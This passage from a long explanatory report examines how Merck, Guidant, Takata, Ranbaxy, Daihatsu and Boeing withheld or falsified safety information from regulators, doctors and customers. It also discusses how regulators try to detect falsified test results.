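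From 2005 to 2007, Kronmal was a paid expert for people suing Merck, and he was still involved in some cases when the article came out. Psaty took no part in the lawsuits, though he had testified at the Senate hearing on Vioxx. Kronmal and Psaty based the article on public court documents and published literature. The plaintiffs' lawyers confirmed that the documents were public but had no other role in the article. David Madigan, a Columbia statistician who lectured on the case in 2012, had also been a paid consultant in the litigation. However, according to mathbabe's *How Big Pharma Cooks Data* (2012), he did not think Merck was an evil company.

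These ties matter little for the figures of 34 and 12, which come from Merck's statistician, but they matter more for Kronmal's reanalysis of the completed trials, where he had to classify causes of death. He counted 57 deaths on Vioxx and 29 on placebo, including 21 on Vioxx and 6 on placebo from heart disease. Merck's on-treatment count attributed 11 deaths on Vioxx and 5 on placebo to clotting events.

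### How early the risk was visible

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 because of a trial called APPROVe, which tested whether 25 mg a day could prevent bowel polyps. The safety board halted the trial earlier that month, when 3.5 percent of patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9 percent on placebo. The difference appeared after about 18 months of treatment. Naproxen could not explain the result because the comparison group took a placebo. Merck told the FDA within days of the trial being halted.

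The Alzheimer's trials had shown something similar a year earlier. In the final data of June 2003, patients on Vioxx had fewer clotting events than patients on placebo during the first 18 months (16 against 32) but more afterwards (26 against 16). Merck's statisticians noticed that the risk seemed to change over time but attributed this to chance, because the overall rates were equal and the company's pooled trials showed no such pattern. This reading was defensible in 2003, but averaging over four years hid the late increase that APPROVe would reveal.

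Merck's chief executive told the Senate in November 2004 that, until the APPROVe trial, the combined trials had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between Vioxx and placebo. Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues tested that claim by pooling 30 placebo-controlled trials to see what an analyst would have found at each date (Medical Xpress, 2009). They counted all clotting events and deaths from any cause.

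| Data available by | Relative risk on Vioxx | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

This evidence gave a hint of danger by the end of 2000 and a fairly solid signal by April 2002. The June 2001 result is borderline, and repeated tests of accumulating data will sometimes reach statistical significance by chance. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* quotes a Merck spokesman as saying that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". Ross and colleagues, who carried it out, had all consulted for plaintiffs. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Ross and colleagues included deaths from all causes, so the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials raised their figures, whereas the chief executive meant only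 confirmed heart events, so both statements could be accurate. But six of the 30 trials had never been published, so outside researchers could not have done the same calculation at the time.

There is a separate dispute over whether Merck's managers deceived themselves or other people. Merck's board paid for a 20-month investigation by a law firm, which found no basis for the claim that senior managers had knowingly put patients at risk. The investigators did criticise "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the danger, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks*. An outside securities lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that nobody should be surprised when a company's own counsel clears it.

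### What the FDA could have asked for

The FDA had much of the evidence. In June 2000 it received VIGOR and early data on cardiovascular events in the Alzheimer's trials, and a year later it received the death counts. An FDA memo of March 2002 recorded 29 deaths on Vioxx and 15 on placebo, according to KFF Health News' *2002 Study Submitted to FDA Showed Possible Heart Risks Related To Vioxx*. The next month the agency approved a new label that described the VIGOR heart results and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. But the label also cited the Alzheimer's trials as showing no increase in cardiovascular risk. The Sun Journal reported that Lourdes Villalba, the FDA medical officer responsible for Vioxx, later told the agency's advisers that "we were not asleep at the wheel" and that the data conflicted.

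Reports of individual deaths would not have shown whether Vioxx increased mortality, because deaths are expected among 80-year-olds with memory problems. The excess was visible only when deaths in the Vioxx and placebo groups were compared, and Merck had chosen how to make that comparison. An inspector who checked every death in the company's July 2001 update against hospital records would probably have found nothing false in it.

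The FDA could have asked Merck to count deaths in both trials by assigned group, up to a common date, and to show the on-treatment figures alongside. When it learned from Merck that trial 078 had no monitoring board, it could have asked for independent statisticians to review the unblinded results. It could also have asked whether anyone at Merck had already analysed the deaths another way. The statistician had done so in a memo written three months before the company filed its update.

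## Telling the regulator but not doctors in the Guidant case

Guidant, an Indianapolis company that made heart devices, told the FDA how often one of its models was failing, but it did not tell the doctors who implanted that model or their patients.

### How the defibrillator failed

An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest and monitors the heart's rhythm. If the heart starts to beat chaotically, which can kill within minutes, the device shocks it to restore a normal rhythm.

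In Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR, the insulation around a high-voltage wire could deteriorate. Current from a shock could then jump to the device's titanium case instead of reaching the heart, and could burn out the circuits, preventing further shocks. In a July notice, the FDA (2005) told doctors that the device gave no sign of impending failure and that no test could predict which units would fail. Some units failed during planned shocks in a clinic, where staff could step in, but elsewhere the first sign of the fault could be a shock that failed to reach the patient's heart.

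### From the fix to the recall

Guidant first spotted the problem in February 2002 and changed its manufacturing process that April, according to HealthDay's *Heart Device Maker Stayed Silent on Defects, Critics Claim* (2005). It made a second change in November. It did not take back the older units, and doctors implanted some 4,000 of them over about a year, including 1,300 that Guidant shipped from its own stock, according to the *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006), which the company commissioned. The New York Times editorial *When a Heart Device Short-Circuits* (2005) argued that few doctors would have wanted to implant a unit with a flaw that newer ones lacked.

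Joshua Oukrop, a student with an inherited heart disease, received his Prizm 2 DR in 2001. On 4 March 2005 Guidant learned that another patient with the same model had gone into cardiac arrest and survived (Meier, 2005, *New Report of Problems at Guidant*). Ten days later Oukrop died on a cycling trip in Utah, aged 21. Both devices had short-circuited. The FDA received Guidant's reports of the two cases on 10 May, well over 30 days after the company heard of the first, although it is unclear when Guidant established why that device had failed.

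Oukrop's doctors in Minneapolis, Robert Hauser and Barry Maron, searched the FDA's public database and found similar failures. Their team had 47 other patients with the same model. In mid-May they met Guidant officials, and Maron asked how the company planned to publicize the problem. By his account, the officials said they did not think they needed to and that it would be inadvisable, because patients might be confused about whether to have the device replaced. Maron's team contacted its own patients anyway.

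Guidant wrote to doctors on 23 May, as the New York Times was about to publish an article on the fault. On 17 June, at the FDA's urging, it recalled about 29,000 devices, including two related models, the Contak Renewal and Renewal 2, that could also short-circuit (Meier (2005), in *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices*). The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. When an implant is recalled, patients and their doctors decide case by case whether to have surgery.

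### What the FDA had on file

Defibrillator makers must send the FDA an annual report showing how often each model fails and why. *F.D.A. Had Report of Short Circuit in Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) describes the report Guidant filed in February 2005. A table on page 60 of a 96-page section listed ten Prizm 2 DRs with an "electrical short" between June 2003 and May 2004. Guidant gave doctors only an estimate that 98.14 percent of units would still be working after three and a half years, which counted faults and run-down batteries together.

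The FDA had a policy of reviewing annual reports within 90 days, but the head of its device center could not say how often staff met that deadline. Hauser thought that prompt disclosure might have saved Oukrop. But Oukrop died within weeks of the filing, so even a review completed on time could have come too late. Guidant's delay may have mattered more. It took eight months to file this report, compared with three in each of the previous three years. The FDA would have had the figures by about September 2004 if Guidant had kept to its earlier timetable.

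The FDA refused the New York Times's request for Guidant's annual reports. In August 2005 the newspaper quoted an official who called the information "a trade secret and exempt from release". The newspaper appealed, and in September the agency reversed its decision without giving a specific reason and released much of the data. A detailed failure analysis might help a competitor, but a simple count such as ten seems unlikely to. The FDA also raised a more practical objection, that staff would have to go through hundreds of paper filings a year to decide what to release. In 2005 Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, asked the agency whether the employee assigned to the device had also reviewed its annual reports.

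| Information about the Prizm 2 DR | When the FDA had it | When doctors had it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of individual failures | From 2002 | In a public database, if they knew what to look for |
| The 2002 manufacturing change | 2003 | May 2005 |
| Yearly count of short circuits | February 2005 | September 2005, after the newspaper's appeal |
| Guidant's assessment of the risk | Kept at the company for inspectors | Not routinely provided |

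Guidant told the FDA more than it told doctors, but the FDA's information also had gaps. Guidant maintained that it had made every required report, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* alleges that in August 2003 the company falsely told the agency that the design changes did not affect safety. If so, the FDA knew about the changes and later about the short circuits, but not that the changes were meant to prevent the short circuits. Guidant's earlier annual reports had also used a vaguer term for the short circuits, "electrical overstress".

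The public database gave little warning. Guidant's reports of short circuits rose from about 2 in 2002 to 8 in 2003 and 11 in 2004, with 4 more in the first three months of 2005. But the database received tens of thousands of reports a year, and their wording often left the cause unclear. Hauser and Maron found the pattern only after a death, when they knew which model and fault to search for.

### Rare failures and risky operations

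Guidant argued that the device was reliable and that warning people could lead to needless surgery. By June 2005 it knew of 28 failures in about 26,000 units made before the change, or roughly 0.11 percent. It denied that money had influenced its decision, although Johnson & Johnson had agreed in December 2004 to buy the company for $25.4 billion.

Replacing a defibrillator is riskier than that failure rate might suggest. *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006) surveyed 17 Canadian centers and found that of 533 patients who had a device replaced because of a warning, 5.8 percent needed another operation and two died. A longer follow-up by Gould, Gula and colleagues found a similar rate of repeat operations, 5.9 percent. The rate was much lower at the Mayo Clinic, where 1.24 percent of 732 replacements, most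 of them routine, led to another procedure, according to HealthDay (2006).

Suppose 10,000 patients have the older Prizm 2 DR. In September 2005 Guidant projected that 0.10 to 0.24 percent of the units still in use would fail, which is 10 to 24 devices if none are replaced. Replacing them all would lead to about 580 second operations at the Canadian rate, or about 120 at Mayo's. At the Canadian death rate, about 38 patients would die, more than if all 24 failures were fatal. That death rate is unreliable because it is based on only two deaths, but the comparison clearly favours leaving most devices alone.

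The failure count was probably too low, because families and hospitals often did not return the devices of patients who died. The fault was also unlikely to show in a unit that had never had to deliver a shock. When Guidant tested 3,279 returned devices, it provoked failures in 0.58 percent of them, although these were not a random sample. Even that rate is well below the level at which replacement generally makes sense. *Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (2006), a decision analysis, put the threshold at about 3 percent for most defibrillator patients, and close to 1 percent where surgery was especially safe or the risk of a fatal rhythm was very high.

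Guidant was therefore right to advise against routine replacement, as it did in June 2005. But it could have given the same advice in 2002, along with the warning.

Doctors implanted 4,000 older units after the fix. Surgical risk does not explain this, because those patients were having an operation anyway and a corrected device would have added no surgical risk. At the observed failure rate, four or five of those units would be expected to fail. Guidant said its data at the time showed nothing unusual. It had seen very few failures in 2002, but it had already thought the fault worth correcting.

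An average is also a poor guide to a particular patient's risk. Oukrop was young, had a high risk of a fatal rhythm and might have depended on a defibrillator for decades. His doctors said they would have replaced his device at once if they had known. Other patients might have kept theirs but gone to hospital immediately if the device beeped, which could mean it was damaged.

A better argument for silence is that doctors might overreact. Canadian doctors replaced 18.3 percent of the devices under warning. If doctors chose the same share of the 10,000 Prizm patients at random for surgery, the operations would prevent at most four failures and, at the Canadian death rate, cause about seven deaths. The warning would then do more harm than good. But the Canadian doctors do not seem to have chosen at random. Of the patients whose devices they replaced, 45 percent had already needed a shock from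 their defibrillator, and 66 percent had received the defibrillator after a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm.

*Malfunctions in implantable cardiac devices* (Burkhardt and Wilkoff, 2005) argued for telling doctors less. Burkhardt and Wilkoff, cardiologists who had consulted for Guidant and its main competitors, suggested that a risk might not need to be communicated if it is smaller than the risk of dying in traffic on the way to the clinic. This threshold sensibly excludes trivial faults, but it would not have excluded the Guidant fault. By December 2005 the company had linked two deaths to the fault among about 26,000 devices, a far higher risk than that of dying on a drive to the clinic.

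Eric Prystowsky, a cardiologist who advised Guidant, thought some hospitals had behaved irrationally by replacing every recalled device. But he told the Indianapolis Business Journal that he would want to know about a fault, and that manufacturers should not withhold information just because some specialists might misuse it.

### What the independent panel found

Guidant announced the panel in June 2005, and its 12 members, mostly physicians, reported in March 2006. They chose whom to interview and met without company staff, but they relied on Guidant for documents and did not check whether the set was complete.

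The panel attributed Guidant's silence largely to a company rule to tell doctors about a problem only if a device performed worse than expected or the company had a new recommendation for patient care. In June 2005 the Prizm 2 DR was still failing less often than Guidant's target, so under that rule there was nothing to announce. The low overall failure rate hid a fault that could kill patients. Myerburg and colleagues concluded that without the newspaper article, Guidant's criteria would have led to neither a letter nor a recall.

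They also found that engineers made most of these decisions with little medical advice. Guidant opened a formal review of the short circuits in May 2002, closed it in April 2003 and reopened it only in November 2004, after 21 failures. The engineer monitoring the problem had seen no need to reopen it sooner because new units had been fixed, but this reasoning overlooked the patients who had old ones. The chief medical officer of the heart-rhythm business learned of the failures from a sales representative at a conference in March 2004, a year before Oukrop died. The group of senior officers responsible for public warnings did not meet about the device until the article was about to be published.

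The panel's account of the Renewal is harder to explain as poor communication. Guidant stopped shipping older Renewals in August 2004, but a committee recommended that hospitals keep implanting the ones they had. It proposed that sales staff explain the resulting shortage as "a manufacturing process/yield issue". In January 2005 the committee noted that by the time the statistics were conclusive, most or all of the old units would be in patients and the question of recalling them would be moot. According to FDAnews' *Court Documents Show Guidant Waited to Warn Physicians, Patients of Device Hazards*, a Texas judge later unsealed a draft letter, which Guidant never sent, warning doctors of possible failures.

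FDA inspectors visited Guidant's Minnesota plant seven times between 2003 and mid-2005 without recording an objection, and the panel found that the company had the reporting procedures the agency required. But the panel judged the decision not to tell doctors and patients inconsistent with informed consent.

The panel recommended that Guidant appoint a physician responsible for patient safety and a standing group of outside experts. Even one failure should go to these experts, it said, if the failure could cause death or serious injury, had a known or suspected cause and was likely to happen in other patients. The Prizm fault would have met that test in 2002. The panel declined to set a minimum number of failures for a warning. It also wanted the company to consider retrieving unfixed stock, and to tell patients who had already received unfixed devices.

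### What changed afterwards

Guidant began to change its practices before the panel reported. From September 2005, its public performance reports listed the type and number of malfunctions for each model and the number of devices in use. The panel welcomed this but noted that the reports still did not show which faults could kill. Guidant also hired 38 people to work on product performance and planned to have senior officers regularly review serious risks.

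Doctors also reconsidered what they told patients. Douglas Zipes, an Indiana cardiologist, said at a meeting covered by Cardiology Today (2005) that doctors needed to discuss possible device failure with patients before the implant. He doubted that anyone in the room had thought this necessary before the recall.

These were changes in practice, and the federal device-reporting rule still does not require manufacturers to notify doctors or patients. But at least one competitor later acted faster. By March 2007, doctors were reporting fractures in the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects Medtronic's defibrillators to the heart. The fractures were no more frequent than in other wires, but they occurred in an unusual place. NEJM reported that in October 2007 Medtronic told doctors to stop implanting the wire and withdrew the unused stock.

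## Falsified test data at Takata and other manufacturers

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made more than a fifth of the airbag systems sold worldwide in 2015. For about fifteen years it gave carmakers test reports in which its staff had altered, invented or left out results. Some of its inflators, the devices that fill the airbags with gas, later exploded in crashes and threw metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States. At least 400 injuries have also been alleged there, and about 67 million Takata airbags are under recall.

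Worldwide, the death toll had passed 30 by May 2024, according to Carrier Management (2024), and carmakers have recalled more than 100 million vehicles. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles whose inflators contain a drying agent (Claims Journal, *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk*, 2026). None of those inflators had ruptured, and all the American deaths involved inflators without the agent. Deaths can also take years to confirm. NHTSA confirmed the 28th American death only in September 2024, using new information from Honda about a 2018 crash in Alabama (Claims Journal, 2024).

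### Why the inflators exploded

An airbag inflator is a small steel canister. In a crash, an igniter lights a booster charge, which lights the main propellant, a set of pressed tablets or wafers. These burn from the outside in, and the gas escapes through vents and fills the bag within a fraction of a second. Designers choose the shape of the propellant and the size of the vents so that the gas can leave about as fast as it forms. If the propellant burns too fast, gas forms faster than it can escape, and the pressure can burst the canister.

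In the late 1990s, Takata began developing inflators that burned ammonium nitrate. Takata's American subsidiary, TK Holdings (2016), said in a report that NHTSA required that the new propellant was less toxic than the alternatives, safer to manufacture and more efficient at producing gas, so the inflators could be smaller and lighter. But ammonium nitrate readily absorbs water. Takata's handling rules in 2000 allowed workers to expose the propellant for only 15 minutes when the relative humidity was above 60 percent.

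NHTSA hired a chemist, Harold Blomquist, to review the research into the ruptures. The *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D* describes a slow process that begins when humid air seeps past the inflator's seals. For the first few years, the booster charge absorbs most of the moisture and protects the main propellant, but it releases that moisture when the car is hot. Daily heating and cooling then make small crystals of ammonium nitrate merge into larger ones, which opens pores in the propellant. When the airbag deploys, the damaged propellant burns all at once instead of layer by layer.

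Orbital ATK's *Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report*, which ten carmakers commissioned, found that a rupture required both moisture and repeated exposure to high temperatures. Heat alone does not cause one, because it dries the propellant out. Blomquist estimated that an inflator could become dangerous between 6 and 25 years after manufacture, depending on the local climate.

### What a validation test measures

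Before a carmaker buys an inflator, the supplier has to show that the inflator meets the carmaker's specification. Engineers first test prototypes (design validation) and then units from the production line (production validation). In a ballistic test, they fire the inflator inside a sealed tank and record how the pressure rises over time. Too little pressure leaves the airbag soft, and too much can burst the inflator. They repeat the test at hot, cold and ordinary temperatures, and on units they have baked, shaken, dropped or exposed to damp. Other tests measure how toxic the gas is.

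The US government sets no specification for inflators, though its crash standards limit the forces on a dummy in a whole car. Takata therefore held the raw results, the carmakers held Takata's reports, and NHTSA was two steps removed from the tests. If the agency had asked a carmaker for its validation reports, the carmaker could have unknowingly provided false ones.

### What Takata admitted

Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in early 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion, mostly in restitution. It admitted deceiving carmakers with false test data from about 2000 to about 2015, according to the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Most of the false data concerned ballistic performance or the gases the inflator released, because the ammonium nitrate inflators had trouble meeting the carmakers' limits on both.

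Three executives called the practice "XX-ing" the data. One wrote in February 2004 that he was "manipulating" results for an inflator already in production. A year later, two of them agreed by e-mail that they had no choice. In April 2005, one told a junior engineer, "Please do XX," and copied in the other two. That June, another wrote that they needed to "cross the bridge together".

TK Holdings gave NHTSA a more detailed account of how the first false reports arose. In February 2000 a carmaker told Takata to use a batwing-shaped wafer, although Takata's engineers worried that its density would vary. Production was due to start in June, and the normal tests take more than three months. In April Takata reported pressure results as compliant when some were outside the limits. In late May three inflators ruptured during testing, and the final report of 23 June did not mention the ruptures.

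That autumn two Takata engineers documented the errors in internal reports. One of them noted that some of the data in the June report did not exist. Takata apparently acted on neither report, but it did change how it processed the propellant's fuel, which it suspected of causing the ruptures. When it repeated the tests, none of the inflators ruptured. It did not tell the carmaker about the repeat tests either.

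Takata's plea agreement says that key executives in Japan and the United States knew about the false data, and that staff had complained to senior managers at the American subsidiary about the data's integrity. Takata set up a compliance committee and a whistleblower hotline in about 2006, but neither identified the fraud. Senior executives knew of at least some of the falsification by 2009, yet the company disciplined nobody until 2015, and those most involved kept their positions or were promoted. Prosecutors charged three executives, though the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion* says that an indictment is only an allegation.

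### After the inflators began to rupture

Takata learned in 2003 that an inflator had ruptured in a car in Switzerland, and it concluded that a worker had loaded too much propellant. After four more ruptures in 2007 and 2008, a carmaker recalled inflators from particular production lots. Takata then blamed a weak press, and later propellant that had absorbed moisture while sitting on the assembly line over weekends. Each theory supported a limited recall. In August 2013 an inflator that none of the recalls had covered ruptured in Florida, and by May 2014 Takata suspected that the cause was years of exposure to humid air.

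Some of these theories were reasonable, because the early inflators did have manufacturing faults. But carmakers were judging the theories without all the evidence, because from about 2008 the three executives continued to withhold accurate test results from them, including results in which inflators had ruptured.

Takata also misled the regulator directly, according to NHTSA, though its examples date from after the ruptures began. NHTSA asked Takata for information about the first recalls in late 2009 and closed its inquiry in 2010. The U.S. Department of Transportation later said that Takata had been giving NHTSA selective, incomplete or inaccurate data since at least 2009. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of November 2015 mentions a January 2012 presentation that contained inaccurate information. Takata did not admit to that in the order, but it did admit that it had failed to explain some documents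 by the deadline and had reported the defect late, though it said it had not believed at the time that a report was due.

### Whether honest reports would have prevented the deaths

TK Holdings argues that the tests it misreported had little to do with the later ruptures. A statistician it consulted found that inflators made before the fuel change of 2000 had ruptured in cars no more often than those made after it. Takata had an interest in this conclusion because it was facing claims from injured people. But Blomquist, who worked for the regulator, also found that the standard tests do not appear to detect humidity damage. Their hot phase dries the propellant, and their cold phase draws in air that holds very little water. Fraunhofer, a German laboratory working for Takata, found that the primary propellant held only 50 to 60 percent as much moisture after these tests as it did in inflators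 returned from Florida.

Accurate test reports would therefore probably not have revealed the humidity problem to carmakers. They would have shown that the inflators missed the carmakers' specifications and sometimes burst, and Takata accepted in its plea agreement that carmakers would then have insisted on a repair or refused the product. A repair might have changed little, because the new fuel process seemed to fix the test failures but left the propellant just as sensitive to moisture. If carmakers had refused the inflators, they would have kept them out of cars even though nobody yet understood the main danger.

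### Why reanalysis often misses falsified data

Suppose a supplier fires 20 inflators and three exceed the pressure limit. If it reports only that the average is within the limit, its report is true but selective, and a carmaker that obtains all 20 readings will quickly find the three failures. But if the supplier replaces those three readings with passing ones, the carmaker will find nothing wrong however it reanalyses the data. Psaty and Kronmal could recount the deaths in Merck's Alzheimer's trials because the records of who had died were sound.

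Investigators can sometimes detect invented data. Real measurements vary, so a series that is too smooth is suspicious, as is the same pressure curve recorded under two serial numbers. However, if someone changes only a few readings in a real data set, a statistician will find very little evidence of it. Investigators then need the original instrument records, a new test of the product or a witness.

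### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, falsified evidence about how long its medicines lasted. To set an expiry date, a company stores samples at a fixed temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy tested some batches weeks or months later than the dates it reported to the FDA. It also ran some tests on the same day or a few days apart when they should have been months apart. It had kept some samples in a refrigerator, where drugs generally break down more slowly.

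In 2004, Dinesh Thakur, a manager at Ranbaxy, was checking the data behind the company's drug applications at his supervisor's request when he found fabricated data for many products and countries. The supervisor took the findings to a committee of the board, and both men later left the company. Thakur began writing to the FDA in 2005. FDA inspectors visited a Ranbaxy factory in early 2006, federal agents searched the company's New Jersey offices in 2007, and the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 of its drugs in 2008. In 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling substandard drugs and making false statements to the FDA. The false statements it admitted were in annual reports from 2006 and 2007, but Thakur's findings suggest that the practice began years earlier.

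Nobody has shown that the false dates injured a patient. In 2009 the FDA said it had no evidence that Ranbaxy's drugs on the American market were below standard and had identified no health risk from them. That is only partly reassuring, because a laboratory can measure how much active ingredient a tablet contains today but cannot tell whether anyone tested an earlier batch in its ninth month, and repeating a two-year storage study takes two years. A weak antibiotic or HIV drug could also fail a patient without anyone suspecting the tablet.

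### Daihatsu

Daihatsu, a Japanese maker of small cars that Toyota owns, cheated on the tests a new model must pass before going on sale. In April 2023, after an employee reported the cheating, the company disclosed that it had altered door linings for side-impact tests on cars it built for export. Toyota and Daihatsu then brought in an outside committee, which reported in December 2023 that it had found 174 irregularities affecting 64 models and three engines. The oldest dated from 1989, and irregularities became more common after 2014.

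In 143 of the 174 cases, staff had made false entries in test reports. In another 28 they had tampered with the vehicle or the test, and in three they had manipulated the raw data. In some crash tests they triggered the airbag with a timer, so the test could not show whether the car's own sensors would have set it off. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules, under which engineers felt that a crash test had to succeed the first time. Takata's plea agreement similarly cites failed tests and "immovable production deadlines".

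Most of Daihatsu's cars met the safety standards, but neither the company nor Japan's transport ministry could be sure of that until someone ran the tests properly. The main exceptions were two minicars whose doors might not unlock after a side impact, which led to a recall of about 320,000 vehicles. Daihatsu had stopped shipping all its models, and by April 2024 the ministry had checked those in production and allowed shipments to resume. The ministry had also withdrawn its approval for three small trucks because of how Daihatsu had obtained it.

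### How regulators look for falsified results

Retained samples let a regulator repeat a test. American rules require drug companies to keep enough of each batch for at least two full rounds of testing, generally until a year after the expiry date. But the manufacturer usually stores the samples and could substitute better ones. Small samples also miss rare faults. If one inflator in 1,000 is defective, firing 100 at random has about a 10 percent chance of finding a bad one. A 95 percent chance requires firing about 3,000, and each firing destroys the inflator. By March 2016 Takata had test-fired more than 220,000 inflators taken from cars on the road, far more than any carmaker would test before a purchase.

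Unannounced inspections give staff no time to hide or alter evidence, so an inspector may find an unlisted refrigerator full of samples or a laboratory notebook that differs from the official report. For many years the FDA usually gave foreign drug factories weeks of notice, but in May 2025 it said it would make more surprise visits abroad. Even on a surprise visit, an inspector can read only a fraction of the files in the few days available. If somebody falsified a result years ago and altered every related document to match, the records will look consistent. NHTSA had less opportunity to find mismatched records at Takata because it does not approve inflators before they go on sale.

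An audit trail is a log in which laboratory software automatically records who entered, changed or deleted each result and when. A carmaker with access to such a log at Takata might have seen engineers removing failed tests. But the log would not have revealed the fraud if the engineers had left the laboratory's records intact and typed different numbers into the report. Staff can also get around a log by sharing a password, or by running an unofficial trial first and logging only the tests they expect to pass. After the fraud came to light, Takata promised a "data vault" that would preserve its records for at least 30 years. That would make later deletion harder but would not stop anyone from entering a false result.

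Regulators can also send someone to watch the test. This guards against invented results, but the manufacturer may still prepare the specimen, and an observer may not notice a modified door lining. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised an emissions test and made its diesel cars run cleaner during it. Observers also cannot attend every test. Daihatsu had to crash one hybrid model sideways into a pole on both the left and the right. Officials watched the left-side test and relied on the company to report the right-side results, but Daihatsu submitted the left-side results for both.

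Employees exposed the fraud at Ranbaxy and Daihatsu. Takata's engineers had reported the false data in writing by November 2000, fifteen years before the company disciplined anyone, but there is no sign that their reports reached the carmaker. Thakur's evidence led to an investigation because he sent it to the FDA, but the guilty plea still took almost eight years.

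## Incomplete disclosure to the aviation regulator in the Boeing 737 MAX case

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots' manuals did not mention that software. Boeing had told some FAA staff about a late change that made the software more powerful, but not the FAA office that decides what pilots must learn.

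### What the software did

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The company put larger engines on the existing 737, which sits so low that they had to be mounted further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a test manoeuvre called a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that airline pilots would not normally fly, the nose tended to rise and the control column went slack, whereas FAA rules require it to resist smoothly.

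Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail.

Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and counter it within about four seconds, which made a single sensor look acceptable. But in a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA about this result, because no rule specifically required it to, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic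 staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

At first MCAS could activate only in a wind-up turn, at about 60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound. In March 2016 Boeing lowered the minimum to 20 percent, so MCAS could activate at nearly any speed the MAX flies, including just after take-off. Boeing also significantly increased the software's power to lower the nose, as AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) describes. A false sensor reading could now cause a dive close to the ground. When FAA (2022) reviewed the design, the first three safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the way it reset and repeated its commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser.

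### Which parts of the FAA knew

The FAA had to decide whether the MAX was safe to fly and how much training pilots of the previous 737 would need to switch to it. Two groups with different staff and managers made these decisions. The Aircraft Evaluation Group compared the new model with the old one and chose a training level from A to E. Level B meant a few hours on a computer or tablet, while Level D generally meant time in a full-flight simulator. The Group also published a report on the aircraft, and airlines' manuals and training had to cover the systems it described.

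Boeing had made Level B a design goal for the MAX. Simulator training could have cost it up to $1 million per plane, according to the Star-Telegram.

In June 2015 Boeing told the Group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was true at the time. Boeing later widened the range of conditions in which MCAS could activate and told FAA staff on the safety side but not the Group, according to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which Boeing signed in January 2021. On the safety side, FAA flight-test staff knew of the changes but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to findings by the transport department's inspector general reported by Courthouse News. Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the changes.

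| Part of the FAA | Its job | What Boeing told it about the wider range before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test staff | Test the aircraft in flight | Told of the change |
| Certification engineers | Judge whether the design is safe | Not told, according to the inspector general |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training | Told only of the original, narrow range |

An international panel of aviation regulators, quoted by the House committee, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in touch with one another. The panel believed that if technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have identified the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control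 column.

### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. He flew simulators rather than aircraft, and he recommended to the FAA what pilots should learn and what their manuals should contain. In March 2016, the same month Boeing widened MCAS's operating range, he asked the FAA to leave the system out of the flight crew manual because it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. In August the Group provisionally approved Level B training, and Forkner noted in an e-mail that this assumed no significant changes to the aircraft's systems.

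On 15 November 2016 Forkner was flying a MAX simulator when MCAS seemed to activate at low speed. He told his deputy in a chat message that it was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The deputy replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them.

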